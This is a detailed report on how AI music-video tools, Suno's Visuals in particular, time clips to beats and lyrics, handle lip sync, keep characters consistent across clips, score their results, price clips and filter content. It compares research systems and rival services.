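Software finds beats by looking for onsets, the moments when a drum hit or a new note makes the sound suddenly louder at some frequencies. Some onsets, such as the start of a sung word, can fall between beats, so a beat tracker looks for the regular pulse that best fits the onsets. It can also estimate which beats are downbeats, the first in each bar.

MVWeaver collects downbeats and strong onsets, merges any that are within 0.3 seconds of each other, and uses the resulting list as possible places for a cut. AgentMV moves each planned cut to the nearest beat, unless that beat is too far away. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *YingVideo-MV*, divide a song at peaks in onset strength so that the pieces last about one bar on average. With four beats to a bar,

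bar length in seconds = 4 × 60 ÷ beats per minute

A Visuals clip can last up to 15 seconds, and the number of four-beat bars that fit in that time is the song's tempo in beats per minute divided by 16. At 128 beats a minute, a full-length clip holds exactly eight bars. At 120, each bar lasts 2 seconds, so the clip ends halfway through the eighth bar.

Video frames cause a smaller timing problem. At 24 frames a second and 128 beats a minute, a beat lasts 11.25 frames, so most beats fall between two frames. Moving one cut to the nearest frame shifts it by at most 1/48 of a second, which hardly anyone would notice. But if a program made a clip for every beat and rounded each to 11 frames, the cuts would be 1.3 seconds early after a minute. AutoMV avoids this by planning all start and end times in whole frames, which keeps the video the same length as the music.

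All three systems use SongFormer, a model that divides a recording into sections and labels them, to find the verses and choruses. MVWeaver also measures how loud each section is, so the planning software can save the busiest pictures for the loudest chorus. Suno may have an advantage because many of its users label the verses and choruses in their lyrics, but the labels don't include times, so Suno would still have to find where each section begins.

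### Lyrics: timing and meaning

AutoMV first separates the voice from the instruments. Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, transcribes the voice and timestamps each line. Google's Gemini model then looks up the lyrics online and corrects the text and timestamps. AgentMV uses Whisper to timestamp every word.

Suno could skip transcription for songs whose lyrics it already has. It would only need forced alignment, in which software breaks the known words into speech sounds and finds where they best fit in the recording, keeping them in order. This is usually easier than recognising unknown words, but it can go wrong if the singer repeats a line or adds an "oh yeah" that isn't in the text.

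"Pick up on your lyrics" probably means that the pictures reflect what the words are about, since Brody mentions lip sync separately. In AutoMV, Gemini divides the song into segments of 3 to 15 seconds and describes a scene, mood and action to suit the words in each one. A second model turns these descriptions into detailed prompts.

Taking a song's words too literally can produce a strange video. Li and colleagues tested versions of their planning model on *Superpower*, a sarcastic and playfully confrontational song by G.E.M. One version, trained only on the visual choices in real music videos, took the title literally and gave the singer a stage magician and his assistants. The full version fit the song's attitude much better by giving the magic to the singer, who turns a man into a toy and destroys a television.

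The full version had also learned from explanations that connect each song to its video. Li and colleagues used 1,841 real songs and videos for training, but Gemini wrote the explanations, so they are plausible guesses about why a director chose an image. Apparently, they can still help.

### Putting music into the video model

A script can include dancing in the chorus, but specifying when each foot should land is difficult. To time the steps, the video model needs information from the song's audio.

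*SingDance* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two networks besides its video model to convert a song into features, which are lists of numbers that describe the sound at each moment. A network trained on speech supplies information for the mouth, and one trained on music supplies rhythm and structure for the body. The software lines up the features with the video frames. In ten of its 30 layers, the video model compares each part of a frame with the features from the same moment and adds a weighted mixture of them to that part, a method called cross-attention. YingVideo-MV also uses cross-attention, whereas H3 processes sound and picture together in one sequence.

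SingDance can adjust the influence of the prompt and the sound separately. At each step of noise removal, the model makes three estimates: a basic one without the user's prompt or the sound, one with the prompt, and one with both. The program combines them as follows:

estimate used = basic + p × (with prompt − basic) + s × (with both − with prompt)

Feng and colleagues set p to 5 and s to 4. A larger s makes the video follow the sound more strongly.

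*Joint and Cross-Modal Video-Audio Generation and Editing* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that most work on matching rhythm generates music for an existing video. Developers who want to generate video for an existing song therefore have less research to build on.

### Lip sync, and why singing is harder than speech

Early lip-sync programs divided speech into its sounds and gave each one a fixed mouth shape, according to *InterSing* (2026). A "b" closed the lips, for example, and an "oo" rounded them. Newer systems learn the movements from videos.

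*SyncEdit* (2026) distinguishes two approaches. One changes the mouth in an existing video to match new sound and leaves most of the shot unchanged. The other uses the sound to animate a reference image, which usually gives less control over the background, head and expression. Visuals looks more like the second, because users can start with a picture and a song. Suno could also combine them by generating a clip and then correcting the mouth.

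AutoMV gives its lip-sync model only the separated voice, so that drums and guitars don't cause errors in the lip-sync, and then puts the full song back over the video. It uses this model only for lines where mouth movements matter, such as the start of a chorus. MVWeaver also uses separate video models for singing shots and other shots.

The software also needs to control whether the person on screen sings, since a user might want the woman in the yellow raincoat to wait silently while her voice plays over the scene. SingDance has a switch for this. Feng and colleagues trained the model on about 300,000 five-second clips, mostly of people speaking but including 12,000 of people listening to someone off screen. They then added 48,000 dance clips in which nobody mouthed the words. From the speaking and dancing clips, SingDance learned to generate people who sing while they dance, although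 no training video showed anyone doing both.

Feng and colleagues tried to control Wan-S2V, a model designed for speech, through the prompt alone, but the person in the video mostly kept mouthing the words. A Visuals user who writes "she doesn't sing" in a prompt may have the same problem. SingDance's switch applies to one person for a whole clip, so it can't handle a duet or a singer who stops halfway through.

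Singing is harder to animate than speech. *SFQA* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points to differences in rhythm, expression and the size of the movements, and to a shortage of singing videos for training. A speaker passes through a vowel in a fraction of a second, but a singer may hold it for three seconds. At 24 frames a second, the model then has to keep the mouth open for 72 frames without making the face look frozen. Rap has the opposite problem, because at eight syllables a second each syllable gets only three frames. *Apollo* (2026), which presents a model that generates sound and video together, reports clear lip-sync failures in two rival models, especially with rap.

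Instruments and sung rhythms also weaken the connection between the sound and the lips. *From Talking to Singing* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a program that detects fake videos by checking whether the face fits the voice. The program's scores for real and fake videos overlapped by 26 per cent for talking and 78 per cent for singing, so it could barely tell real singing videos from fake ones. The paper tested a detector, but a video generator has to learn the same connection.

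Gao and colleagues also found that quality varied widely with the input picture and the song's language. They made 5,184 short singing videos with 12 methods, using 100 portraits and 36 pieces of music, and had 18 people rate them. The raters liked the results much less for Chinese songs than for English ones, while the style of music made little difference. The results were especially poor for faces in profile and faces partly covered by accessories. The methods date from 2023 to 2025, so newer models may cope better, but a user will probably get better lip sync from a picture in which the face is uncovered and turned toward the camera.

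### Measuring the rhythm

The usual measure of rhythm is the beat alignment score. Software tracks points on a dancer's body and finds movement beats, the moments when the body briefly slows down, as an arm does at the end of a swing. It then measures how far each one is from the nearest beat in the music:

beat alignment = (1 ÷ n) × Σ exp(−dᵢ² ÷ 2σ²)

Here n is the number of movement beats, dᵢ is the distance in seconds from movement beat i to the nearest musical beat, and Σ adds up the results for all movement beats. Feng and colleagues set σ to 0.05 seconds. A movement exactly on the beat then scores 1, one that misses by 0.05 seconds scores 0.61, and one that misses by 0.1 seconds scores 0.14.

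Real videos of people singing and dancing score only 0.28 on this measure. SingDance scores 0.27, or 0.25 without its music features, and Wan-S2V scores 0.26.

These numbers are close to what a dancer who ignored the music would get. At 120 beats a minute, the beats are half a second apart, and movements at random times would score on average about

0.05 × √(2π) ÷ 0.5 = 0.25

The result is higher for faster songs and lower for slower ones. Real dancers follow the music, but they also move between beats, and the software counts every slowing of the body as an attempt to hit a beat. The score is therefore a poor guide to whether one video feels more rhythmic than another. Viewers' judgments are better evidence. In a blind comparison, viewers preferred SingDance's rhythm to Wan-S2V's in 61 per cent of votes for singing and dancing, and in 68 per cent for dancing alone.

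The score also has an obvious loophole. A person who nods once, exactly on a beat, and then stands still gets a perfect 1. Feng and colleagues therefore add a coverage score:

coverage = musical beats with a movement beat within 0.1 seconds ÷ all musical beats

If the song has 32 beats, the single nod scores 3 per cent on coverage. Real singing and dancing scores 29 per cent, SingDance 26 and Wan-S2V 20. But coverage penalises a singer who stands still during a quiet verse, even though stillness may suit the song. Neither measure accounts for the camera, the lighting, the cuts or whether a drummer is hitting the right drum.

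Wang and colleagues use the name BeatAlign for a different measure, which compares cuts with downbeats. AgentMV's score of 0.67 therefore doesn't mean that its characters dance better than SingDance's.

### Measuring the lips

The two common lip-sync scores come from SyncNet. *LPIPS-AttnWav2Lip* (2026) describes SyncNet as the first end-to-end lip-sync network, meaning it learned directly from video and sound. SyncNet converts a fifth of a second of mouth movement into one list of numbers and a fifth of a second of sound into another. If the movement and sound match, the lists should be similar.

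The software compares them at many different offsets, usually from 15 frames early to 15 frames late:

D(k) = average over t of ‖vₜ − aₜ₊ₖ‖

Here vₜ is the list for the mouth at time t, aₜ₊ₖ is the list for the sound k frames later, and the double bars mean the distance between them. The scores are then

LSE-D = smallest D(k)

LSE-C = median D(k) − smallest D(k)

LSE stands for lip-sync error, D for distance and C for confidence. Good lip sync should give a low distance and a high confidence. If the best offset gives a distance of 8 and the median is 14, the confidence is 6. A confidence near zero means that no offset fits much better than the others.

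Because the software chooses the best offset, a constant delay barely changes either score, although many viewers would notice if the singer's mouth were always a fifth of a second late. The software reports the offset separately, but neither Feng and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues include it in their results.

The scores also agree only partly with people's opinions of singing. Gao and colleagues ranked videos by LSE-C and by viewers' ratings of how well sound and picture matched. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.50, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. VALOR, a general model for comparing sound, video and text, reached 0.87, but it had an advantage because the researchers trained it on other ratings from the same study.

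SingDance and Wan-S2V both get worse SyncNet distances for singing than for speech, rising from 7.6 to 8.9 for SingDance and from 8.3 to 9.4 for Wan-S2V. The models may animate singing less accurately, or SyncNet may be less reliable when instruments are playing or the singer's head moves while dancing. Scores for real singers on the same songs would help separate these explanations.

The confidence score is harder to trust when a model has been trained to raise it. Chen and colleagues used the score to help choose the preferred examples for training YingVideo-MV. The model's score then rose from 5.88 to 6.07, compared with 5.61 for InfiniteTalk, its closest rival. Viewers rated the two models' lip sync almost the same, at 4.5 out of 5 for YingVideo-MV and 4.4 for InfiniteTalk. The confidence scores also come largely from videos of people talking, so they are weak evidence of how well a model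 matches lips to singing.

### Why joined clips drift

Clips generated separately can differ in anything the prompt and references don't specify. Wang and colleagues show a character whose face and clothes gradually change during a video. The changes are easiest to notice when the character returns after a long absence.

Reusing the same written description of a character helps keep their appearance consistent throughout a video. AutoMV keeps a list of its characters with details such as hair, skin colour, clothes and age, and reuses a character's description whenever they appear. Music professionals rated its character consistency at 3.07 out of 5 with this list and 1.22 without it, compared with 3.79 for videos made by people.

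AutoMV doesn't keep reference pictures of places, and Li and colleagues found that its clips moved between unrelated settings. AgentMV and MVWeaver first generate pictures of the characters and locations, then use them to make the starting images for clips. MVWeaver also has reusable outfits. A Visuals user might therefore prepare a picture of the empty railway platform as well as one of the woman, if the tool accepts both for the same clip.

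Starting each clip from the end of the previous one also helps. AutoMV uses only the last frame when it builds a shot of up to 15 seconds from shorter pieces. A single frame doesn't show how fast a person is walking or whether their arm is rising or falling, so some systems use several frames.

Some systems limit the build-up of mistakes better than others. *Lip Forcing* (2026) reports that X-Dub, which extends videos piece by piece, soon produced garish colours or a changed face. The paper's own system also generates video in order, but it kept the face and background stable for three minutes after training on clips just over three seconds long.

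YingVideo-MV generates all the pieces of a long video together. It divides the video into overlapping windows and removes a little noise from each, then shifts the boundaries and repeats. No frame stays at the edge of a window throughout, so the joins are less likely to show. This improved a standard measure of video quality by about 6 per cent. Suno could use this method, but its users can't because it runs inside the generator.

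Planning all the shots in advance helps keep lasting changes consistent. If the woman loses her coat in the second verse, she shouldn't be wearing it in the next chorus. Li and colleagues found that AutoMV kept track of what people looked like but not of what had happened to them. MVWeaver develops an idea for the whole video into stages, then scenes, then shots, passing information about people and places from one level to the next. Someone using Visuals can do much the same with a written list of shots.

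### How well the complete systems work

Tang and colleagues tested AutoMV on 30 released songs in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Musicians, directors and other music professionals compared its videos with the songs' original videos and with the output of two commercial services, OpenArt and Revid.ai. They rated each video from 1 to 5 on twelve criteria. AutoMV scored 2.42 overall, OpenArt 1.45 and Revid.ai 1.06. Tang and colleagues also removed parts of AutoMV to see what each contributed.

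| Version | Lip sync | Match of sound and picture | Storytelling | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete AutoMV | 2.67 | 2.10 | 2.18 | 2.42 |
| Without lyrics and their times | 2.64 | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.81 |
| Without the character list | 2.70 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 1.84 |
| Without automatic checks | 2.33 | 2.22 | 2.11 | 2.08 |
| Made by people | 3.48 | 3.02 | 2.71 | 2.90 |

Removing the lyrics nearly halved the score for matching sound and picture, but removing the character list, which contains nothing about the music, had almost the same effect. The professionals may have scored confusing videos lower on everything. The table is therefore better evidence that the lyrics and the character list both improve a video than that either one improves its timing.

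The overall marks also understate how far AutoMV is behind human directors, because a tenth of each mark is for "AI novelty", on which AutoMV got 1.83 and the human videos 1.05. Without that criterion, the marks would be about 2.5 for AutoMV and 3.1 for the human videos.

MVWeaver does better than AutoMV, although the evidence is thin. Li and colleagues compared the two systems' plans for 20 songs, using the same language model and image generator for both. An AI judge that didn't know which system had made each plan gave MVWeaver 4.08 out of 5 for interpreting the song and 4.10 for continuity between shots, against 3.06 and 3.10 for AutoMV. MVWeaver still scored 3.82 and 3.90 without what it had learned from real music videos, so its step-by-step planning and reusable pictures probably matter more.

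AI judges can be badly wrong about music videos. When Tang and colleagues had Gemini score the videos in their own test, its scores came to about 4.1 for Revid.ai and 4.2 for the human-made videos, while the professionals had rated them almost two points apart. MVWeaver's comparison used a newer AI judge, which may be better, but people's opinions are still more convincing. In a blind test with 34 people, MVWeaver beat AutoMV in 69 per cent of votes on overall quality, but the test used only ten pairs of videos, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have changed the result considerably.

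The evidence for AgentMV is weaker still. Wang and colleagues compared it with AutoMV and two older systems on excerpts from five songs. AgentMV's cuts scored 0.67 for alignment with downbeats, while the others scored about 0.1. In a separate test on five complete songs, removing the step that moves cuts to beats lowered AgentMV's score from 0.82 to 0.32. That step does almost exactly what the score measures, so the results show that the step works but not that viewers enjoy the video more.

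When a passage such as a chorus repeats, AgentMV can reuse the beginning of the earlier clip and generate a new ending. This raised the visual similarity between related passages from 0.43 to 0.48, but the pictures fitted the lyrics very slightly less well. Some similarity is inevitable when footage is reused, and Wang and colleagues didn't ask viewers whether they liked seeing it again.

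## What a video costs, on Visuals and elsewhere

A three-minute video made with Visuals costs about $30 if every clip works the first time, and could easily cost $45 to $60 if the user also pays for failed attempts. These estimates use the prices Hans reported two days after the launch. Brody gives no prices in the announcement.

### Packs and plans

Hans lists four packs of Visual credits, which don't expire. A ten-second clip in Standard quality costs 300 credits, so its price in dollars depends on the pack.

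| Pack | Price | Price per credit | Ten-second Standard clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 credits | $14.99 | 0.60 cents | $1.80 |
| 5,500 credits | $29.99 | 0.55 cents | $1.64 |
| 20,000 credits | $99.99 | 0.50 cents | $1.50 |
| 40,000 credits | $199.99 | 0.50 cents | $1.50 |

There is no reason to buy the largest pack, since two packs of 20,000 cost a cent less.

Hans gives no rate for other lengths and says only that Fast quality is cheaper. If Suno charges by the second, a 15-second Standard clip costs 450 credits, and the smallest pack pays for five of them. But Google, for example, charges the same for a clip of four, six or eight seconds from its Veo 3.1 Lite model in Flow, its video program. Suno could also charge more per second for long clips, because they need disproportionately more computation.

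Pro and Premier subscribers temporarily get a limited number of Visual credits to try the tool, though Hans doesn't say how many. Free users may have to subscribe before they can buy any. In spring 2026, before Visuals existed, Suno sold extra song credits only to subscribers, who could spend them only while their subscription was active. If the same rules apply to Visual credits, a free user would have to buy at least a month of Pro, for $10, in addition to the credits for a first full video.

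Suno introduced a more expensive subscription, Platinum, along with Visuals. It costs $120 a month, or $100 a month with annual billing, and includes 20,000 Visual credits, 15,000 song credits and 120 downloads each month. *¿Cuánto cuesta Suno en 2026?* (Blanco, 2026) lists 20 downloads for Pro and 60 for Premier. Hans doesn't say whether exporting a video uses a download.

With annual billing, Platinum costs one cent more than buying its Visual credits as a pack, so the song credits and downloads are almost free. Platinum is still a bad deal for someone who rarely makes videos. Premier costs $24 a month with annual billing. Making two three-minute videos in a month takes two 5,500-credit packs if no clips fail, which brings the total to $83.98. A third video raises it to $113.97, which makes Platinum cheaper. If a quarter of the clips fail, Platinum is already cheaper at two videos.

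That calculation applies only if the subscriber makes videos every month. The song credits in Suno's subscriptions don't carry over to the next month, and Platinum's Visual credits may not either. Someone who releases a song every few months would do better with packs.

Brody doesn't explain why Suno keeps the two kinds of credits separate, but the difference in price is a likely reason. A song costs 2 cents on the Pro plan, so the $30 for a full video would pay for 1,500 songs. If songs and videos used the same balance at the same price per credit, one video would use up three months of a Pro subscriber's credits.

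### A three-minute song

The song about the last train needs 18 ten-second clips, which take

18 × 300 = 5,400 credits

or $27 to $32, depending on the price per credit. In practice, the user would buy the 5,500-credit pack for $29.99. That leaves 100 credits, too few for even one more attempt at a ten-second Standard clip.

The pack will almost certainly run out before the video is finished. If half of all versions are usable, a run succeeds 75 per cent of the time, so the chance that all 18 succeed is

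0.75¹⁸ ≈ 0.006

or about one in 180. On average the video takes 24 runs, or 7,200 credits. The user could buy the two smallest packs together, which provide 8,000 credits for $44.98. That pays for 26 runs, which would be enough about four times in five.

If the prompt is confusing or the picture of the singer is unsuitable, both versions of a clip are likely to fail. If half of the runs produce nothing usable, the video takes an average of 36 runs, or 10,800 credits. Two packs of 5,500 credits would cover this for $59.98.

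These amounts assume that 300 credits pay for both versions, which Hans doesn't state outright. Suno's older products provide some evidence for both readings. Whittaker reports that Suno charges once for each pair of animated cover loops. For songs, Suno charges for each version separately, so 50 credits buy ten songs, made in five runs of two. If Suno charges for clips the way it does for songs, a run costs 600 Visual credits.

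| Outcome | Runs | Cost if 300 credits cover both versions | Cost if each version takes 300 credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run succeeds | 18 | $30 | $60 |
| Half of the versions are unusable | 24 | $45 | $90 |
| Half of the runs are unusable | 36 | $60 | $115 |

The amounts in the table are for the cheapest combination of packs, rounded to the nearest dollar. The lower prices are more likely to be right. Hans writes that Suno makes two versions of a clip and that the smallest pack covers about eight clips, which suggests that Suno charges once for both versions. If the trial credits are enough for one ten-second Standard run, a subscriber can check this by seeing whether the balance falls by 300 or 600.

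Reusing the chorus clips saves almost no money. The 14 clips still to be made take 4,200 credits, which is more than the smallest pack contains, and two of those packs cost $29.98, one cent less than the 5,500-credit pack. However, reusing the clips leaves 1,300 credits in the 5,500-credit pack, enough for four more attempts.

Testing ideas in Fast quality can also waste money, because the Standard clip may look different. Testing saves money only if it prevents enough failed Standard runs, for example by showing that a prompt never produces the right camera movement. Using Fast for the final clips would be cheaper, and it may be good enough for wide shots or a video that people will watch on phones.

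The simplest way to save money is to make a shorter video. The 20-second chorus takes two clips, or 600 credits, which cost $3.60 at the smallest pack's rate. The $14.99 pack would leave enough credits for six more attempts, and 20 seconds is plenty for promoting a song on TikTok.

### Has video only recently become affordable?

Suno's animated covers were cheaper than Visuals and already cast doubt on Brody's claim that only enterprises could afford video. By March 2026, a run of ten-second covers cost the equivalent of at most 80 cents on the Pro plan. A ten-second Standard clip in Visuals costs about twice as much, at $1.50 to $1.80. Three minutes of animated covers would have cost about $14.

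Users get far more for a few dollars with the newer clips. But prices are only a rough guide to what it costs to generate a video. Suno may have sold animated covers at a loss to attract attention, or it may be making a large profit on Visuals. Testing Brody's claim would require comparing the computing cost and waiting time for similar clips on older and newer models. Neither Brody nor Hans gives a generation time for Visuals, even for Fast.

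There are good technical reasons why generation could have become much cheaper. The computation for a clip is roughly

number of steps × estimates per step × computation per estimate

and developers can reduce all three. H3, for example, makes one estimate per step instead of two. To reduce the number of steps, developers often train a copy of a model to reach in one step the point that the original reaches after several. If a model goes from 40 steps with two estimates each to 8 steps with one, the network runs 8 times instead of 80. The clip then takes about a tenth of the computation, if each estimate takes as much as before.

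Using fewer steps usually lowers quality, because the model has fewer chances to correct its rough early estimates. Fine detail may suffer, and different attempts at a prompt may look more alike. Visuals' Fast quality might use fewer steps than Standard, or it might use a smaller picture or a smaller model. Any of these would make a clip quicker and cheaper to generate.

Faster hardware also helps, but it doesn't necessarily make a clip cheaper. If a new processor is three times as fast and costs three times as much to rent, the user waits less but the computation costs the same. Speed results are also hard to compare unless each is reported with the number of processors, the size and length of the video, and the number of steps.

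Even at current prices, a full music video costs three to six times as much as a month of Pro, and most people who have used Suno have never paid for the service. Full videos therefore aren't really affordable "for everyone", to use Brody's phrase. A single clip for a birthday or a joke is much easier to justify.

### The same three minutes elsewhere

Some other services charge less than Suno for three minutes of video. Adobe's *CREDIT ADD-ON PLANS* lists Australian prices for extra monthly credits, which work in Firefly, its general image and video generator. Tunee, an AI music service, also makes music videos. A customer quotes the price of its Basic plan in *Question about the video*, a thread on the company's forum. The table assumes that every clip succeeds.

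| Service | Clips for three minutes | Price of the credits used | Smallest purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visuals, Standard | 18 of 10 seconds | $27–32 | $29.99 for one pack |
| Adobe Firefly | 36 of 5 seconds | A$25–30 | A$32.98 for two months |
| Google Flow, Veo 3.1 Lite | 23 of 8 seconds | 230 credits | Depends on the subscription |
| Tunee Basic | 6 of 30 seconds | $11–14 | $18 for one month |

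Visuals isn't cheaper than Tunee, at least before counting failed clips, and it probably isn't cheaper than Firefly, though Hans writes that it is cheaper than the well-known AI video tools. If an Australian dollar is worth about 70 US cents, two months of Adobe's smallest add-on cost about $23, including tax. That add-on covers only 20 clips a month, so a user in a hurry would have to buy the next size up, at A$49.49 or about $35. These comparisons ignore picture quality, which could easily matter more than ten dollars.

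Firefly's five-second clips suit the example song because each covers exactly two bars, a normal interval between cuts in a music video. But the user has to write or adapt 36 prompts instead of 18, keep the woman's face and coat consistent across all the clips, and join them to the song in an editor. If she sings on screen, the user also needs a way to match her lips to the words. The listed prices don't include any of this work.

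Flow's clips fit the song less neatly. An eight-second clip covers three bars with half a second left over, so the user would trim each clip to 7.5 seconds and need 24 clips, or 240 credits. The cuts would often fall partway through the song's four-bar phrases. Trimming six-second clips to two bars would put a cut at the end of every phrase, but it takes 36 clips and 360 credits. Subscribers to Google AI Ultra, a higher-priced plan, use half as many credits.

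Google lets subscribers to the Ultra 20x plan make Veo 3.1 Lite clips in Flow without using credits if they accept lower priority. They can reject as many clips as they like and lose only time. For someone who already has this subscription, Flow could be the cheapest way to make a video that needs many attempts. The clips are only 720p, which is lower than ordinary HD television but acceptable on a phone.

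Tunee's clips are longer, so fewer need to be joined. The Basic plan costs $18 a month, or $15 with annual billing, and covers about eight 30-second videos made with ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. A three-minute song needs six, which leaves two spare attempts. The customer in the forum thread had a four-minute song and worked out that all eight would have to succeed. The reply confirmed this was roughly right and suggested making a video for only the best 30 to 90 seconds of a song.

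Long clips are riskier, however. If each ten-second stretch independently has an even chance of being usable, only one 30-second clip in eight is usable from start to finish. The user could keep the good stretches, but would then have to do the cutting and joining that the longer clips were supposed to avoid. Tunee's price advantage could disappear after a few bad clips, since two months of Basic cost $36.

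Other music-video services do more of the planning. Neural Frames' *Turn Your Suno Song into an AI Music Video* describes how a user downloads a song from Suno, uploads it to Neural Frames and chooses a visual style. A feature called Autopilot helps build a storyboard, and the user refines the scenes before the software produces the video. Neural Frames also offers a timeline, control over individual frames, and pictures that react to the sound.

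Visuals has less of this planning help, at least in Brody's description, but it is easier to start with because the song is already in the user's library. Every outside service requires a copy of the song, and downloading it uses one of the 20 downloads in a Pro subscriber's plan. This matters little for one finished song but could annoy someone who wants to test videos for many drafts.

Spreading the work over two months to save money is risky because companies replace their models quickly. Google scheduled Veo 3.1 Fast, Veo 3.1 Quality and Omni Flash 1.1 for retirement from Flow on 5 December 2026. A user who made half a video with one of them in November would have to use a different model to finish it after that date, and the new model might draw the woman and her raincoat differently.

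## Filters, content checks and watermarks

Suno checks the prompts and files that users submit to Visuals, as well as the clips it generates. Suno says its filters may block prompts that other video tools accept. Nobody outside Suno appears to have published a test of these filters, so their accuracy is unknown.

### Suno's principles and a model it didn't train

The safeguards follow four principles that Shulman (2026) published on 6 August in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*: people make great music, technology should open new possibilities for creative people, AI should enable originality rather than imitation, and music benefits when more people make it. The principle on imitation affects Visuals most directly.

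When training its song model, Suno leaves artists' names out of the descriptions that accompany the music, so that the model is less likely to connect a name in a prompt with that artist's sound. The music itself stays in the training data, so the model could still learn to sound like a particular artist.

Suno couldn't take the same precaution with H3, because MiniMax trained it. Hans reports that Suno's FAQ mentions extra protections in H3 Move but not the model's training data. If H3 learned what a famous singer looks like, Suno has to either remove that through more training, which is hard to do completely, or catch the results with filters. The filters therefore probably matter more for Visuals than for songs. They don't affect people who download H3 and run it themselves.

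### Before Suno makes a clip

The first time someone tries to upload an image or a video, Suno reminds them that Visuals is for original work. It also asks them to confirm that they have the rights to any file they use. This confirmation doesn't verify that they have those rights, but it makes it harder for them to claim later that they didn't know they needed them.

Stereogum's *Suno Pulls Reviled Mary J. Blige Ad* (2026) reports that in September Suno withdrew an advertisement featuring the singer, claiming that someone had misled it about her approval. If Suno can be wrong about permission in its own advertising, a user's confirmation that they have it is weak evidence, especially since users can be as young as 13.

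The text and visual filters come next. According to Brody, Suno designed them to block prompts and uploads that try to use or depict specific artists, public figures or copyrighted works. He doesn't explain how they work. A simple text filter looks for names on a list, while a more flexible one uses a language model to judge what the prompt asks for. An image filter can turn a face into a list of numbers and compare it with the lists for known faces:

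similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results, and the double bars mean the length of the arrow that a list represents. The similarity is 1 if the arrows point the same way and close to 0 if the faces have little in common. The software blocks the picture if the similarity is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more pictures of celebrities but also blocks more pictures of people who just look like one.

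This method only works for people whose faces are already in the database, which probably includes film stars but not a user's classmates. If someone uploads a classmate's photo without asking, the classmate has to rely mainly on Suno's rule against using a real person's likeness without permission, and on someone reporting the clip.

For song prompts, Shulman writes that Suno instead replaces an artist's name with a description of musical characteristics, although according to a Suno help page, songs with well-known names may not generate at all. Substitution makes less sense for video. A song in someone's style can be described by genre, tempo and type of voice, but a request for a video of a particular singer is mostly about that person.

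### How software recognises a recording

Suno also checks uploads for copyrighted audio with help from Audible Magic and ACRCloud, which identify recordings, and Musixmatch, which has a large database of lyrics. According to Suno's *Ensuring Content Integrity*, the company built Audible Magic's technology into the upload process for features that turn users' own sounds into songs. These checks matter for Visuals because a song in the library may contain uploaded audio, and an uploaded video may have a soundtrack.

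Audio fingerprinting compares a compact signature of a sound with signatures in a database. In one well-known method, the software finds the strongest frequencies at each moment and groups them into pairs. It stores each pair as a short code containing the two frequencies and the time between them. Background noise hides some pairs, but many usually survive.

A few matching codes could be a coincidence, so the software also checks their timing. Suppose three codes occur 2.0, 3.1 and 5.4 seconds into an upload, and 62.0, 63.1 and 65.4 seconds into a released song. The difference is 60 seconds each time, which suggests that the upload contains the song from the one-minute mark. If dozens of codes agree like this, coincidence is very unlikely.

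Matching also has to cope with ordinary changes to a recording. Audible Magic gives the example of a Weezer track that someone raised by a semitone so that guitarists could play along without retuning. That multiplies every frequency by

2^(1/12) ≈ 1.06

so the fingerprint can't depend only on exact frequencies. Audible Magic says it designed its standard system to handle such shifts. In general, a more tolerant system also runs a greater risk of matching recordings that have nothing to do with each other.

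A match shows that an upload probably contains a known recording, but not whether the user has permission to use it. A musician who uploads their own released song could get the same match as someone who copied it. The lack of a match proves even less, because the recording may not be in the database. A new performance of an old song is also a different recording. Its melody and words may still belong to someone else, and lyrics checks help identify the words.

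### Checking the finished clip

Suno runs the same filters again on the generated clip, along with tools from other companies, before the user sees it. This second check is useful because a harmless prompt can produce a forbidden result. For example, the prompt "a pop star in a silver dress" names nobody, but the model might draw a real singer.

The check also looks for violations of Suno's wider rules. Suno's *Community Guidelines*, updated on 6 August 2026, prohibit hate speech, graphic violence, sexually explicit content and the exploitation of minors, among other things. Their summary mentions "deceptive audio presented as real" but not deceptive video, perhaps because Suno wrote it three months before Visuals came out. The *Safety Center* has a broader rule against deliberately deceptive content, which would cover a fake news clip.

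Even a fairly accurate check can block far more good clips than bad ones. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 clips break the rules, and that the software catches 95 per cent of those but wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the others. It then blocks

100 × 0.95 = 95 bad clips

99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998 acceptable clips

More than 95 per cent of the blocked clips would be acceptable, and five bad clips would still get through. These rates are illustrative because Suno hasn't published its own.

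The video about the last train takes 24 runs, which produce 48 versions, so the same 2 per cent error rate would block about one good clip. But the errors might not be spread evenly. If the woman in the reference picture resembles an actor, the software could block nearly every clip she appears in.

Brody doesn't say whether users pay for blocked clips, so this is worth checking with the trial credits.

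### When filters block legitimate work

Suno's song filters had already annoyed some paying users before Visuals came out. In *I Pay for Suno but Copyright Filters Block Most Cover Song Creations*, a post on the Turkish complaints site Şikayetvar, a professional musician who uses Suno to arrange popular songs for live shows and social media says the filters frequently blocked the lyrics or the music, even though Suno offers a feature for covers. This is one person's account, and the musician doesn't mention having licences for the songs.

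Video tools have similar problems. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* describes how OpenAI's video app went from allowing SpongeBob in a Nazi uniform to refusing some public-domain characters within about a week of its launch in autumn 2025. Kaiber, another AI video company, acknowledges on its help page *Why was my generation blocked due to content moderation?* that users may get an error even when nothing seems inappropriate. Flags can trigger the error, as can text in an image that the software can't read.

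Brody anticipates the complaint in the launch post, writing that prompts that work on other video platforms may fail on Suno and "that's by design". This is a reasonable answer for someone who wants a video of Taylor Swift, but it doesn't help someone whose original character looks a bit like a famous one. Brody doesn't mention a way to appeal against a blocked prompt. The Community Guidelines offer appeals against action on content or accounts, but it's unclear whether that includes blocked prompts.

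Well-known musicians have good reasons to want a music video with their own face in it, but the filters are supposed to block specific artists and could stop them from making one. To allow this, Suno would need a way to verify that the person uploading the photo is the person in it or has their permission, and Brody's post doesn't describe one.

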